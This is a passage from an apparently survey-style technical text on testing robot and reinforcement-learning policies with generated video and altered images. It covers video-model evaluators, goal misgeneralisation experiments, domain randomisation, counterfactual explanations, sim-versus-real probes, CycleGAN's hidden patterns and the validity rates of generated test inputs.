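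Each test of an altered scene begins with an image editor changing the picture from the overhead camera. A second specially trained version of Veo 2 then generates matching pictures for the other three cameras. The policy and the video model take turns for eight seconds of video, and a person decides whether the robot succeeded.

Choromanski and colleagues checked the evaluator against more than 1,600 real trials. They first used it to rank eight versions of the policy, known as checkpoints, on 80 combinations of ordinary scenes and instructions, and the ranking was accurate. For altered scenes they used five of the checkpoints and four kinds of change: a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. The unfamiliar object changes the task as well as the scene's appearance. After generating the altered scenes, they rebuilt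 them on real tables as closely as they could.

For the checkpoint that did best in ordinary scenes, predicted and real success rates across the four kinds of change had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, though four data points can't firmly establish a correlation. The evaluator predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most. The MMRV, calculated here over kinds of change instead of policies, was 0.06. A single pair in the wrong order, with real success rates 12 percentage points apart, would produce that value.

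Predicted success rates were lower than real ones in both ordinary and altered scenes, so the raw scores would make a usable robot look worse than it is. The evaluator compared the five checkpoints well on scenes with cloths and toys. It separated them poorly on unfamiliar objects, where their success rates were all low and differed less.

The videos also showed how the robot might fail, which success rates leave out. When the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot in the video approached a familiar banana instead, and such mistakes accounted for a large share of the failures with unfamiliar objects. In other generated scenes, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Choromanski and colleagues recreated these scenes with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. Such specific predictions are impressive when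 they come true, but a tester also needs to know how many of the dangers in generated videos do not occur in reality.

The generated videos were not always physically possible. In one, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The evaluator predicted well despite such errors, which favours judging a test by its predictions over strictly requiring realism, at least for comparing policies on short tasks.

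### What makes generated episodes agree with real ones

If a test is worth what it has predicted, developers need to know which features of a video model improve its predictions. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied video models from a competition with more than 100 teams. They took vision-language-action policies trained on real-robot data, ran them inside the video models, and collected 324,000 short video segments. At 20 to 30 segments per full episode, that makes roughly 11,000 to 16,000 episodes. People compared each generated episode with its real counterpart and gave it 2 points if the outcome was the same and 0 if it was not, plus 1 point in either case if the video was physically believable.

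Ma and colleagues then correlated this human score with automatic measures of video quality across the competition entries.

| Automatic measure | Correlation with the human score |
|---|---|
| Objects keep their appearance from frame to frame | 0.88 |
| Perspective and depth look right | 0.86 |
| The video follows the instruction | 0.84 |
| Contact between robot and objects looks right to a vision-language model | −0.11 |
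| Surfaces keep their colour and texture | −0.42 |
| The background stays the same | −0.45 |

The two lowest values are low because both measures give a good score to a completely still video, whose background and surfaces never change. Such a video does not respond to the policy's actions, so it is useless as a test. Appearance may still matter, since measures of visual fidelity had the strongest correlation of any group, at 0.78. Part of that correlation must come from the human score, which includes a mark for believable video.

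Two design choices stood out in their experiments, the format of the policy's actions and the model's memory. Supplying the actions as a separate stream of numbers barely improved the accuracy of the arm's generated path, which stayed at 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Drawing the planned movements as a picture aligned with the camera image raised it to 0.35. A model that kept the first frame and a compressed record of later ones preserved the scene much better over 40 seconds. Without memory, the output often began well, but then the viewpoint drifted or objects lost their identity.

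The size of the model mattered less. A model with 22 billion parameters scored below one with 2 billion whose earlier training had included robot and driving videos. Ma and colleagues used these lessons to build their own model, GigaWorld-1, and report that it beat a strong general-purpose model by an average of 14.9 percent across six automatic video measures. That average does not show how much better GigaWorld-1 predicts real success. More direct evidence comes from four real tasks, on which its predicted success rates were closer to the real ones than those of three competition entries. The rival models often overestimated success because their videos looked plausible even when the policy's actions were poor.

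Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, find that long episodes also require a video model that can tolerate its own errors. The model learns from clean recordings, but in a test it has to continue from its own imperfect frames, and its errors build up. They added a little noise to the earlier frames during training to teach the model to continue from imperfect input. It could then run for more than ten minutes without breaking down. It used images of only 128 by 128 pixels and about 600 recorded episodes per task, which took one person around six hours to collect.

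Researchers trained four kinds of policy by imitation on real data and ran each from the same 20 starting positions in the video model and on the real robot. Scores in the video model correlated strongly with scores on the robot for all four tasks, which included threading a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. On three of the tasks, the policies scored slightly higher in the video model. All the starting positions resembled the video model's training data, so these results cover familiar scenes and not altered ones.

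Training a video model on failed attempts can reduce this overestimation. In *ProWorld* (2026), the correlation between generated and real success rates over 12 combinations of policy and task was 0.95, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two rival models. Based on a line fitted to the results, a policy with a real success rate of 10 percent would score about 26 percent without failed attempts in the training data and 19 percent with them. The Veo evaluator erred in the opposite direction, so a tester has to measure the bias of each video model rather than apply a standard correction.

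*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even better record. Over 90 matched sessions, a video model's scores for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with real success rates and an MMRV of 0.002. The model generated each video from the session's first image and the policy's sequence of actions, so this was not a closed-loop test. The result is good evidence that the model predicts the consequences of actions, but it does not show whether a policy would behave normally when acting on the model's images.

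### When a good record stops being a guide

The main objection to this view is that a test's record does not show why the test works, so it gives little warning of when the test will stop working. Suppose someone fills the cans on a robot's table with sand. The images stay the same, so RoboART would predict no change in the success rate, even if the robot could no longer lift the cans. A perfect record on twelve visible changes would not reveal this weakness, but anyone who knows how RoboART works can foresee it. Majumdar and colleagues list it among the method's limitations.

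Wu and colleagues warn that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches new situations. In *PlayWorld* (2026), predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.88 across varied policies, but agreement was worst when the video model was trained on human play that did not resemble the policies' behaviour.

The problem is more serious when developers use a test to improve a policy. Training then rewards the policy for finding situations in which the model is too optimistic. Yu and colleagues propose to measure this as an *exploitability gap*:

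$$\mathrm{XGap}=\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is a policy optimised inside the model, $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ its predicted return and $J(\hat\pi)$ its real one. If such a policy succeeds in 90 percent of generated episodes and 50 percent of real ones, the gap is 40 points, even if the model ranked every earlier policy correctly. Among roughly forty studies that used world models to evaluate or improve policies, they found essentially none that reported this gap.

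A defender of the view can reply that testers should keep the record up to date. Testers can use SureSim without knowing why a simulator is wrong. If they run new pairs of real and simulated trials for each new policy, in scenes drawn from those that matter, the confidence interval remains valid even when the simulator becomes less informative. The interval then gets wider, and the testers have to run more real trials to narrow it. An explanation of why a test works is also trustworthy only once it has made correct predictions, as Li and colleagues' explanation did when they wrapped a real robot arm in gift paper.

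This reply works only where real trials are possible. Developers especially want generated video for scenes too dangerous to set up, such as those with broken glass on the floor or a person's hand near the gripper. Choromanski and colleagues could recreate a few such scenes with props, but they acknowledge that limited real testing can't represent the full range. The remaining scenes have no real trials to pair with the generated ones, so a tester needs some other reason to believe that the policy would react to a real hand as it does to a generated one.

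## The view that altered images show which cues a policy follows

When a scene is too dangerous for real trials, testers can partly replace them by finding out which cues the policy follows. Suppose a robot stops for a generated hand in any glove and any light, but carries on when the tester blurs the hand's outline. The outline probably makes it stop, and a real hand has the same outline. In these experiments, the tester changes one cue at a time to infer which cues the policy follows, not how often it will succeed.

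Such experiments are needed because reward often leaves open what a policy has learned. Suppose the goal in every training image is both yellow and shaped like a line. A policy $\pi_c$ that looks for yellow and a policy $\pi_s$ that looks for lines then behave identically:

$$\pi_c(o)=\pi_s(o)\ \text{ for every training image } o\quad\Rightarrow\quad J(\pi_c)=J(\pi_s)$$

An image with a yellow gem and a red line can show which of the two policies training has produced, whereas more episodes of the same kind, or even a perfect copy of the training scenes, cannot.

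The same image does not represent the original domain well. If only lines count as success, $\pi_s$ might succeed in 95 percent of altered episodes and $\pi_c$ in 5 percent, although both succeed in 95 percent of original episodes. The test has worked correctly, but the 90-point difference does not exist in the original domain.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls situations that separate two goals "distinguishing". In its maze game, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, and the rival goal is to reach the top-left corner. Levels with the cheese in that corner are "non-distinguishing", while most others are distinguishing. Moving the cheese changes the starting state rather than the appearance, but the distinction also applies to visual cues.

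### A yellow gem or a red line

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a policy that was rewarded for pursuing the right goal in training competently pursues the wrong one in a new setting. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using modified Procgen games and agents trained with PPO. In one game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

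Moving the coin showed that the agent was not heading for it, but left at least two explanations. The agent might have learned to run right, or to run to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which supports the first explanation. A variant can only distinguish between explanations that predict different behaviour on it, so a diagnosis may require several variants.

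Another experiment varied only visual cues. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time (102 runs, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem).

Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. The object that earned the reward is no longer there, so someone would have to decide whether colour or shape defines the goal before using a metamorphic relation. Even without that decision, the experiment shows which of the two cues the policy follows.

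### The same training, different preferences

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the explanation was more complicated than the obvious one, that the agent had learned "yellow" and not "line". They first noticed that the comparison was uneven. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They rebuilt the game with pure colours and small mazes without dead ends, trained more than 1,000 agents, and tested them in over 10 million episodes.

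In the first experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. Their training differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the levels used in training. As before, most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most navigated as well as they had previously.

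A computer stores an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either grid and earn the same reward. An agent that uses the red grid cannot detect a pure green line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that uses the green grid can detect both objects and tends to choose the line.

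Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this idea by offering agents a red line and a green line on a black background. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the lines should show which grid it used, and this choice accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so shape may have mattered to it.

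These results complicate diagnosis. A tester chooses variants using human categories such as colour and shape, but the policy may have learned something that fits neither. A diagnosis of one agent also may not hold for another trained by the same procedure, so a developer who retrains a policy has to repeat the diagnosis even if only the seed has changed.

Testing a handful of retrained agents may miss rare preferences. In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If such agents occur about once in 500 training runs, a developer would need roughly 1,500 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. However, pure colours are rare in photographs, so this mechanism may matter little outside simple games.

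More recent work suggests that preferences on altered images are nevertheless orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents on one or two goal objects in succession and gave each agent a choice between every possible pair of 24 objects. They then fitted a score $v$ for each object, so that an agent prefers object A to object B with probability

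$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for 90 percent of the remaining pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. A tester may therefore be able to predict an agent's choices on many variants after trying only some of them, at least within one kind of maze.

In these mazes, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of what the results with the yellow gem had suggested. Agents also kept some preference for features of the first goal they were trained on, even when the second goal lacked them, so a tester who knows only the last stage of training may overlook a cue. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, which makes it hard to separate the effects of training history from chance in any single case, though patterns across many agents are more reliable.

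### Cues that familiar scenes hide

The same ambiguity arises with robot policies trained by imitation. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) attributes much of it to training data in which a task tends to appear with a particular scene, camera position or arm path. A policy can then succeed by recognising the scene, without using the instruction.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six vision-language-action policies by changing where objects stood or which object the instruction named. When the requested object swapped places with another, five policies almost always reached for its old position. This didn't show whether they were following the familiar scene or the instruction, because either would have led them there. When the instruction named a different object in an unchanged scene, the two cues led to different places. Three policies went where the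 scene's original task would have sent them, while the others mostly went where the newly requested object had stood during training.

The researchers also blocked a direct connection from the instruction to the actions in one policy, π0.5. This made almost no difference in familiar scenes, where the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. After objects had moved, the same intervention raised correct reaches from 29 to 64 out of 200. The connection had been pulling the arm towards the old position, but tests in familiar scenes could not have revealed this. These experiments changed the state rather than the appearance, so they are only a parallel to visual tests.

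Even a policy that ignores its images will act consistently when they are altered, so consistency alone is not enough to diagnose which cues a policy follows. *PerturBot* (2026) therefore uses a score that also requires the action to change when relevant evidence changes.

### Robots that failed on the plainest images

Training on many random appearances should discourage a policy from relying on any one of them. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, checked what such policies had learned. They used PPO to train two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to reach a red ball. Some agents trained on the simulator's plain images, and others on images in which the colours and textures of everything except the ball changed at random. Some agents received the arm's joint positions as numbers, while others had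 to locate the arm in the image.

The table shows success rates for the Jaco arm, averaged over five seeds, on plain images and on plain images with one alteration.

| Training images | Joint positions supplied | Plain | Yellow ball added | Blue ball added | Red cube added | Arm invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 99.5% | 28.1% | 72.0% | 27.4% | 0.0% |
| Plain | Yes | 99.5% | 45.1% | 91.4% | 25.8% | 0.1% |
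| Randomised | No | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.0% | 63.6% | 0.7% |
| Randomised | Yes | 99.1% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 97.0% | 91.6% |

The agents in the third row succeeded almost every time on randomised images but only 65 percent of the time on plain ones, which Dai and colleagues had expected to be an easy special case. A tester who used randomised scenes to estimate success in the plain simulator would have overestimated it by about 35 percentage points. Agents whose training images changed only between episodes had the same problem, so flicker was not the cause. The other agents trained on randomised images, including both kinds for the Fetch arm, succeeded at least 98 percent of the time on plain images. The 65 percent figure is an average over five seeds, and the best seed did much better, which is another sign that one training run may not represent the next.

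The agents in the first two rows apparently looked for a large patch of red and paid little attention to its shape. Adding a yellow ball, which contains red in RGB encoding, did far more harm than adding a blue ball, which does not. Both balls were equally new to the agents and had the same size and shape, so novelty alone cannot explain the difference. The red cube did at least as much harm as the yellow ball.

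Making the arm invisible is unrealistic, and the results show a weakness of diagnosis by altered images. Seven of the eight kinds of agent, counting both arms, failed almost completely. They may have needed to see the arm, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the strange image may also have disrupted the network in some other way. The eighth kind still succeeded 91.6 percent of the time, so it could manage without seeing the arm. If a policy still succeeds after the tester removes a cue, that is good evidence that it does not need the cue. Failure is more ambiguous, so the tester should compare it with the result of an equally unfamiliar change that leaves the cue alone, as when the blue ball served as a comparison for the yellow one.

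### Letting a network find the cue

In all these experiments, someone had to guess which cue might matter. A *counterfactual image* can suggest candidates. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a minimally changed version of a game image on which the agent chooses a different action. For example, if an agent playing Pacman takes a detour to a pill, but takes the direct route when a ghost is removed from the image, it was probably avoiding the ghost.

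Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, turned the search for such images into a translation problem. They ran a trained agent, sorted the game frames by the action it chose, and treated each action as an image domain:

$$A_i=\{s:\pi(s)=a_i\}$$

Here $s$ is a game frame, and a generator $G(s,a')$ learns to translate it into a frame for which the agent would choose another action $a'$. Unlike RL-CycleGAN, which penalises a translator for changing the value of an action, this method rewards it for changing which action the agent would choose.

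As in Thinker, the method for redrawing game images, the discriminator has two outputs. $D_{\mathrm{src}}$ scores how real a frame looks, and $D_{\mathrm{cls}}$ estimates the probability that the agent would choose a given action. Three losses guide the generator. The adversarial loss serves the same purpose as in CycleGAN but has a different form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_s[D_{\mathrm{src}}(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a'}[D_{\mathrm{src}}(G(s,a'))]-\lambda_{\mathrm{gp}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\big[(\|\nabla D_{\mathrm{src}}(\hat s)\|_2-1)^2\big]$$

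The last term keeps the discriminator's score from changing too steeply between similar frames, which stabilises training. The classification loss pushes the translated frame towards the new action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}=\mathbb{E}_{s,a'}\big[-\log D_{\mathrm{cls}}(a'\mid G(s,a'))\big]$$

The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}$ is Thinker's round-trip penalty with actions instead of image groups. The generator minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{cls}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}}$, with $\lambda_{\mathrm{cls}}=1$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{rec}}=10$. The discriminator learns to predict actions from real frames labelled with the agent's chosen actions.

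The trained generator produces an image in about a hundredth of a second, but the agent chose the intended action on only 46 to 70 percent of the images, depending on the agent and the game. This is well above the 17 to 28 percent that Olson and colleagues' method achieved, and above chance with five or six actions. One likely reason for the failures is that the generator learns from the discriminator's imitation of the agent, not from the agent itself. A tester should therefore run the agent on every counterfactual image and discard those where it does not choose the intended action.

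Huber and colleagues then tested whether the images help people. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards, so that the most important objects were edible blue ghosts for one agent, power pills for another and dangerous ghosts for the third. Participants looked at five frames per agent and named the objects that mattered most to its play. The average score, out of three, was 0.8 for people without counterfactual images, 1.18 for those with images from the older method and 1.65 for those with the new images.

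The comparison may slightly favour the new method. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group and excluded seven from the group with the new images but none from the group without images. One reason for exclusion, never looking at the counterfactual images, could apply only to people who were shown them.

The images did not help participants choose which agent should play for points or for survival, and did not make them more satisfied with the explanations. Some participants complained about visible flaws in the images. Predicting an agent's score requires knowledge of the game as well as knowing that the agent chases blue ghosts. Better generators may at least reduce the flaws, and *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes diffusion models as the new standard for counterfactual images.

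Other limits would remain even if the generated images were perfect. The Pacman agents receive four successive frames, but Huber and colleagues generate only one and repeat it four times, so the agent gets no information about movement. A counterfactual image also explains only a single decision, not a long-term plan. It may add or remove a ghost, which changes the game's state as well as its appearance. The image can therefore help explain why an agent turned left, but it is not suitable for measuring how well the agent performs when only the visuals change.

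### Policies that can tell test images apart

One cue a policy may follow is whether an image comes from a simulator. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained policies to push a T-shaped block by imitating a mixture of simulated and real demonstrations. They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to tell whether an image was simulated or real from a policy's internal numbers. The probe was right every time with the numbers the policy computes directly from the observation, and 74 to 93 percent of the time with those just before the action.

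Wei and colleagues trained policies on data from two simulators, one of which stood in for reality. The policies moved differently in each, in line with the demonstrations from that simulator. Removing the visual difference but keeping the difference in physics lowered success in the simulator that stood in for reality, and adding an explicit label for the simulator restored it. When the physics were also the same, removing the visual difference helped. The policies had used appearance to identify the physics, which is sensible behaviour, so the visual information affected their actions and was not merely present in the network.

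In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much the same in three other tasks: fitting nuts, hanging up a mug and putting a mug away. Their probe identified the domain almost perfectly in every setting. In two of the tasks, policies did worse when the two simulators differed only in physics than when they also looked different.

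Such a policy may act differently on simulated-looking test images than on real ones, even if every object is in the right place. The risk is greatest when training includes both kinds of image, as it does when developers adapt a policy to a simulator before testing it there. A probe can show that the policy can tell the images apart. The tester has to compare the policy's actions on simulated and real images of the same scene to find out whether it acts on the difference.

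## Whether the altered image still shows the same situation

A tester who compares a policy's actions on an original image and an altered one assumes that both show the same situation. The four views differ over how strictly this must be true, and an early experiment with video games shows why scores alone cannot establish whether it is. In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2019) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent scored 302 points after 43 million frames of training.

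They then added small decorations to the screen without changing the rules, and the agent scored almost nothing. For each variant, they trained a UNIT translator to make the altered frames look ordinary again, and let the same agent play from the translated frames.

| Decoration | Score on altered frames | Score on frames translated back |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rectangle the size of a brick | 3 | 362 |
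| A square that moves between three positions | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines in the background | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left | 0 | 338 |

### What the recovered scores show

The agent had kept its skill. The rules and the agent's network were the same in both columns, so only the images can explain the difference. The altered frames must also have contained nearly everything the agent needed, because the translator could get the ball's position only from them. If behaviour should not depend on appearance, then the agent had a clear fault.

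When Gamrian and Goldberg trained the agent further on the variants, it took at least as long to learn them as a new agent did. Someone who saw only that result might have wrongly concluded that the agent had no useful skill to transfer.

The recovered scores show only that the translator preserved enough information for this agent to score well in this game, not that the translations were accurate. The translator often added or removed bricks, and it sometimes lost the ball. The agent's network has a memory, which may have helped it play through frames where the ball was missing, and a smudged brick rarely changes where the paddle should go.

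The score of 362 also doesn't mean that the agent played better than before. Gamrian and Goldberg used the agent's scores in test games to decide which version of the translator to keep. This suited their goal of getting the agent playing again, but in a robustness test it would favour translators that hide the agent's weaknesses. A search for the lowest score, like TACTIC's search for difficult rain, can instead favour translators that damage the scene.

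### Errors that change the task

Road Fighter, a Nintendo racing game, was harder to translate. An agent trained on the first level scored more than 10,000 points there and 0 on each of the three later levels. Translators that redrew the later levels to look like the first raised these scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. The agent drove fast, stayed on the road and recovered from collisions, but it hit too many cars and missed most of the bonuses.

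The translators caused much of the trouble. The game has colourful cars worth 1,000 points each if the player collects them. The translators often drew these cars in red, which made the agent avoid them. They left out other cars, so the agent was more likely to crash into them.

In both cases the agent took a sensible action for the image it received. But that image differed slightly from the game being scored, and better driving could not have recovered the points lost to this mismatch. Some other points were lost because the later levels have narrower roads and sharper turns than the first. The shift was therefore not purely visual, and the scores do not show how much of the loss came from missing cars and how much from harder roads.

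Gamrian and Goldberg probably made the errors worse by collecting frames from an untrained agent. The agent never got far into a level, so some situations in the later levels had no clear counterpart among the frames from level 1. One translator turned a diagonal road on level 2 into the starting position of level 1. A tester can reduce this problem by collecting frames from whole episodes of competent play.

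How much a recoloured car matters depends on the purpose of the test. It spoils a consistency check, because the right action for the altered image is no longer the right action in the game. It also spoils a test meant to stand in for a real road, however realistic the picture looks. Even someone who judges a test by its record might object to such errors, because there is no reason to expect them to affect all policies alike. Suppose one policy scores 9,000 points, of which 4,000 come from bonus cars, and another scores 6,000 without collecting any. If the translator paints every bonus car red, the better policy may fall to 5,000 and rank below the other. The error can be useful only for diagnosis, and only if the tester notices it. Here it suggests that the agent tells bonuses from traffic by colour.

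### Information that people cannot see

A translated image may also contain information that people cannot see. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. An ordinary map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, yet these details returned when CycleGAN turned a photograph into a map and back. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the roof looked solid grey on the map.

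Chu and colleagues amplified the contrast of the map and found a fine pattern in areas that had looked plain. The cycle loss requires the original image to be recoverable but does not require the information to be visible. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the hidden pattern as a loophole in the training objective.

To find out how the pattern worked, Chu and colleagues added random noise $z$ to the map before the return trip. If $G$ draws the map and $F$ redraws the photograph, the effect of the noise is

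$$V=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big\|F(G(x)+z)-F(G(x))\big\|_1$$

$V$ came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of only 3 of the 256 brightness levels, which people can hardly notice. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction, but noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels did little harm. The generator $F$ was therefore getting most of its information from faint pixel-level detail, not from the roads and buildings that a person would see.

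Chu and colleagues also showed that $F$ needed little of the visible map. They could imperceptibly change almost any map so that $F$ produced a photograph of their choice. A translator could likewise paint over an obstacle, encode it in a faint pattern, and restore it perfectly when translating the image back. The cycle loss would be low even though the altered image no longer visibly showed the obstacle.

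Chu and colleagues did not run a policy on the translated images, so we can only infer the consequences for testing. If a translator erases a cup but encodes its position in the hidden pattern, a policy trained on such images could learn to find the cup from that pattern, much as $F$ does. It would succeed in a test where no person could see the cup, then fail with a real camera, whose images contain no such pattern. The risk is greatest when the policy has trained on the translator's output, as with RL-CycleGAN, because a policy that has never received translated images has had no chance to learn the pattern.

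The pattern might also disturb a policy that cannot decode it. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make neural networks give wrong answers, and Chu and colleagues compare CycleGAN's training to a search for such changes. That search targets $F$, not the policy, so the policy may well be unaffected. But a car that swerves when a CycleGAN adds snow could be reacting to this unintended pattern instead of the snow. Baresi and colleagues used a CycleGAN to redraw every frame in their closed-loop driving tests, so the pattern could have caused some of the failures they found.

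### Domains that do not correspond one to one

Hidden patterns help a translator when its input contains more detail than its output should. In the opposite case, the translator adds things that were not in the input. If the photographs show pedestrians and the simulator has none, a discriminator can identify translated images by their empty pavements, so training rewards the generator for adding people.

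Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *StegoGAN*, turned the hidden pattern into a remedy. Let $Y$ be the domain with the extra objects and $X$ the domain without them. To translate an image from $Y$ to $X$, the system first computes a grid of features $z$. A small network $M$ then gives each feature a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it has no counterpart in $X$, and the scores split the features into two parts:

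$$z_{\mathrm{match}}=(1-M(z))\odot z,\qquad z_{\mathrm{unmatch}}=M(z)\odot z$$

The system draws the image in $X$ from $z_{\mathrm{match}}$ alone. It adds faint noise to that image, which destroys any hidden pattern, and passes $z_{\mathrm{unmatch}}$ directly to the generator that reconstructs the original. Because $z_{\mathrm{unmatch}}$ carries the information about the extra objects, reconstruction doesn't require hiding it in the image.

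During training, the generator that translates from $X$ to $Y$ also receives $z_{\mathrm{unmatch}}$ from a real image in $Y$. These features can help its output pass the discriminator, so it has less need to invent objects. After training, the generator runs without these features, and the extra objects should not appear. A penalty on the scores makes $M$ less likely to treat everything as unmatched.

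Wu, Chen and colleagues tested the system on images without the extra objects, so any that appeared in the output were false. In one experiment, all the brain scans in the source collection were healthy and 60 percent of those in the target collection showed tumours. The rate of false tumours was 22.7 percent with CycleGAN and 4.2 percent with StegoGAN. In another, StegoGAN never added a motorway when it turned aerial photographs into maps, even when 65 percent of the training maps contained one. The rival methods added more motorways as that share rose.

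StegoGAN has not solved the problem for policy tests. The strength of its penalty needs tuning because what counts as unmatched is partly subjective. Wu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that any two collections fail to match on close enough inspection. The method also targets invented objects, whereas the Road Fighter translators deleted cars that were in their input. A tester who controls the simulator can more simply add pedestrians to it, or remove the photographs that show them, before training the translator.

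### How often generated tests are wrong

The best counts of faulty test images come from research on image classifiers, which name what a picture shows. This research distinguishes two errors. An image is *invalid* if people cannot recognise it as belonging to the task, such as a smear meant to be a digit. An image fails to *preserve its label* if it is recognisable but now shows something else, such as a 5 that has become a 1. For a policy, an example of the second error would be an altered image in which a cup has moved across the table but nothing looks wrong.

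Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, examined five programs that generate images to make classifiers fail. 84 percent of the images passed automatic validity checks. But among the house-number images that people judged valid, only 38 percent on average still showed the original digit. People judged 90 percent of one program's house-number images valid, but only 9 percent of those still showed the original digit. Most of the apparent mistakes on those images were therefore correct readings of a changed digit.

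The problem persists with newer generators. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) altered the latent codes of three kinds of generator until a classifier failed, then asked people to judge the resulting images. The table gives the share of failure-causing images that both assessors considered valid and that kept their label, calculated from the published counts for the larger of two step sizes.

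| Task | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36% | 44% | 14% |
| House numbers | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 10% | 7% | 43% |
| Teddy bears | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| Pizzas | 60% | 44% | 86% |

The diffusion model did best on two of the three photographic tasks and worst on both kinds of digit. The autoencoder's figures are based on only 14 images for teddy bears and 25 for pizzas. Counting every failure as the classifier's fault would have exaggerated its faults in every cell, in one case more than twentyfold. These programs search for failures, so an ordinary change of weather or lighting should invalidate fewer images. But a label is a very coarse description of a scene. An image can still show a pizza after the pizza has moved, but a robot arm needs to know where the pizza is.

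Methods that tie the new image to the layout of the old one can do much better. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite a caption of the picture, for example by changing cloudy weather to snow. A diffusion model then draws a new picture from the rewritten caption and the edges of the original. In a random sample of 300 images, people found only one that no longer matched its label. But among images that the classifier ResNet18 got wrong, only 82.7 percent were valid.

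Faulty images are naturally more common among failures than in the whole set. Suppose 2 percent of altered images are faulty, and a policy fails on all of these and on 5 percent of the rest. The share of failures that come from faulty images is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.98\times0.05}\approx0.29$$

A generator that is right 98 percent of the time can cause more than a quarter of the reported faults, so checking a random sample of images provides little information about the failures.

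The effect does not fully explain the DILLEMA figures, though. ResNet18 misclassified 53 percent of the altered images. If 17.3 percent of those were invalid, then at least 9 percent of all the altered images were invalid, and a random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 invalid images, but it contained only one. The assessors may have answered somewhat different questions in the two reviews. A correction to a failure count should use the 17.3 percent rate, because it was measured on the misclassified images.

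For driving scenes, people judged that DILLEMA had preserved the road in 98.9 percent of images and the vehicles in all 24 images where they reached a consensus, but the pedestrians in only 11 of 13. Thirteen images is a tiny sample, though errors on pedestrians by a network that labels each pixel of a scene also rose by 34 percentage points in the altered images. Missing pedestrians could account for part of that rise.

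### Whether automatic checks agree with people

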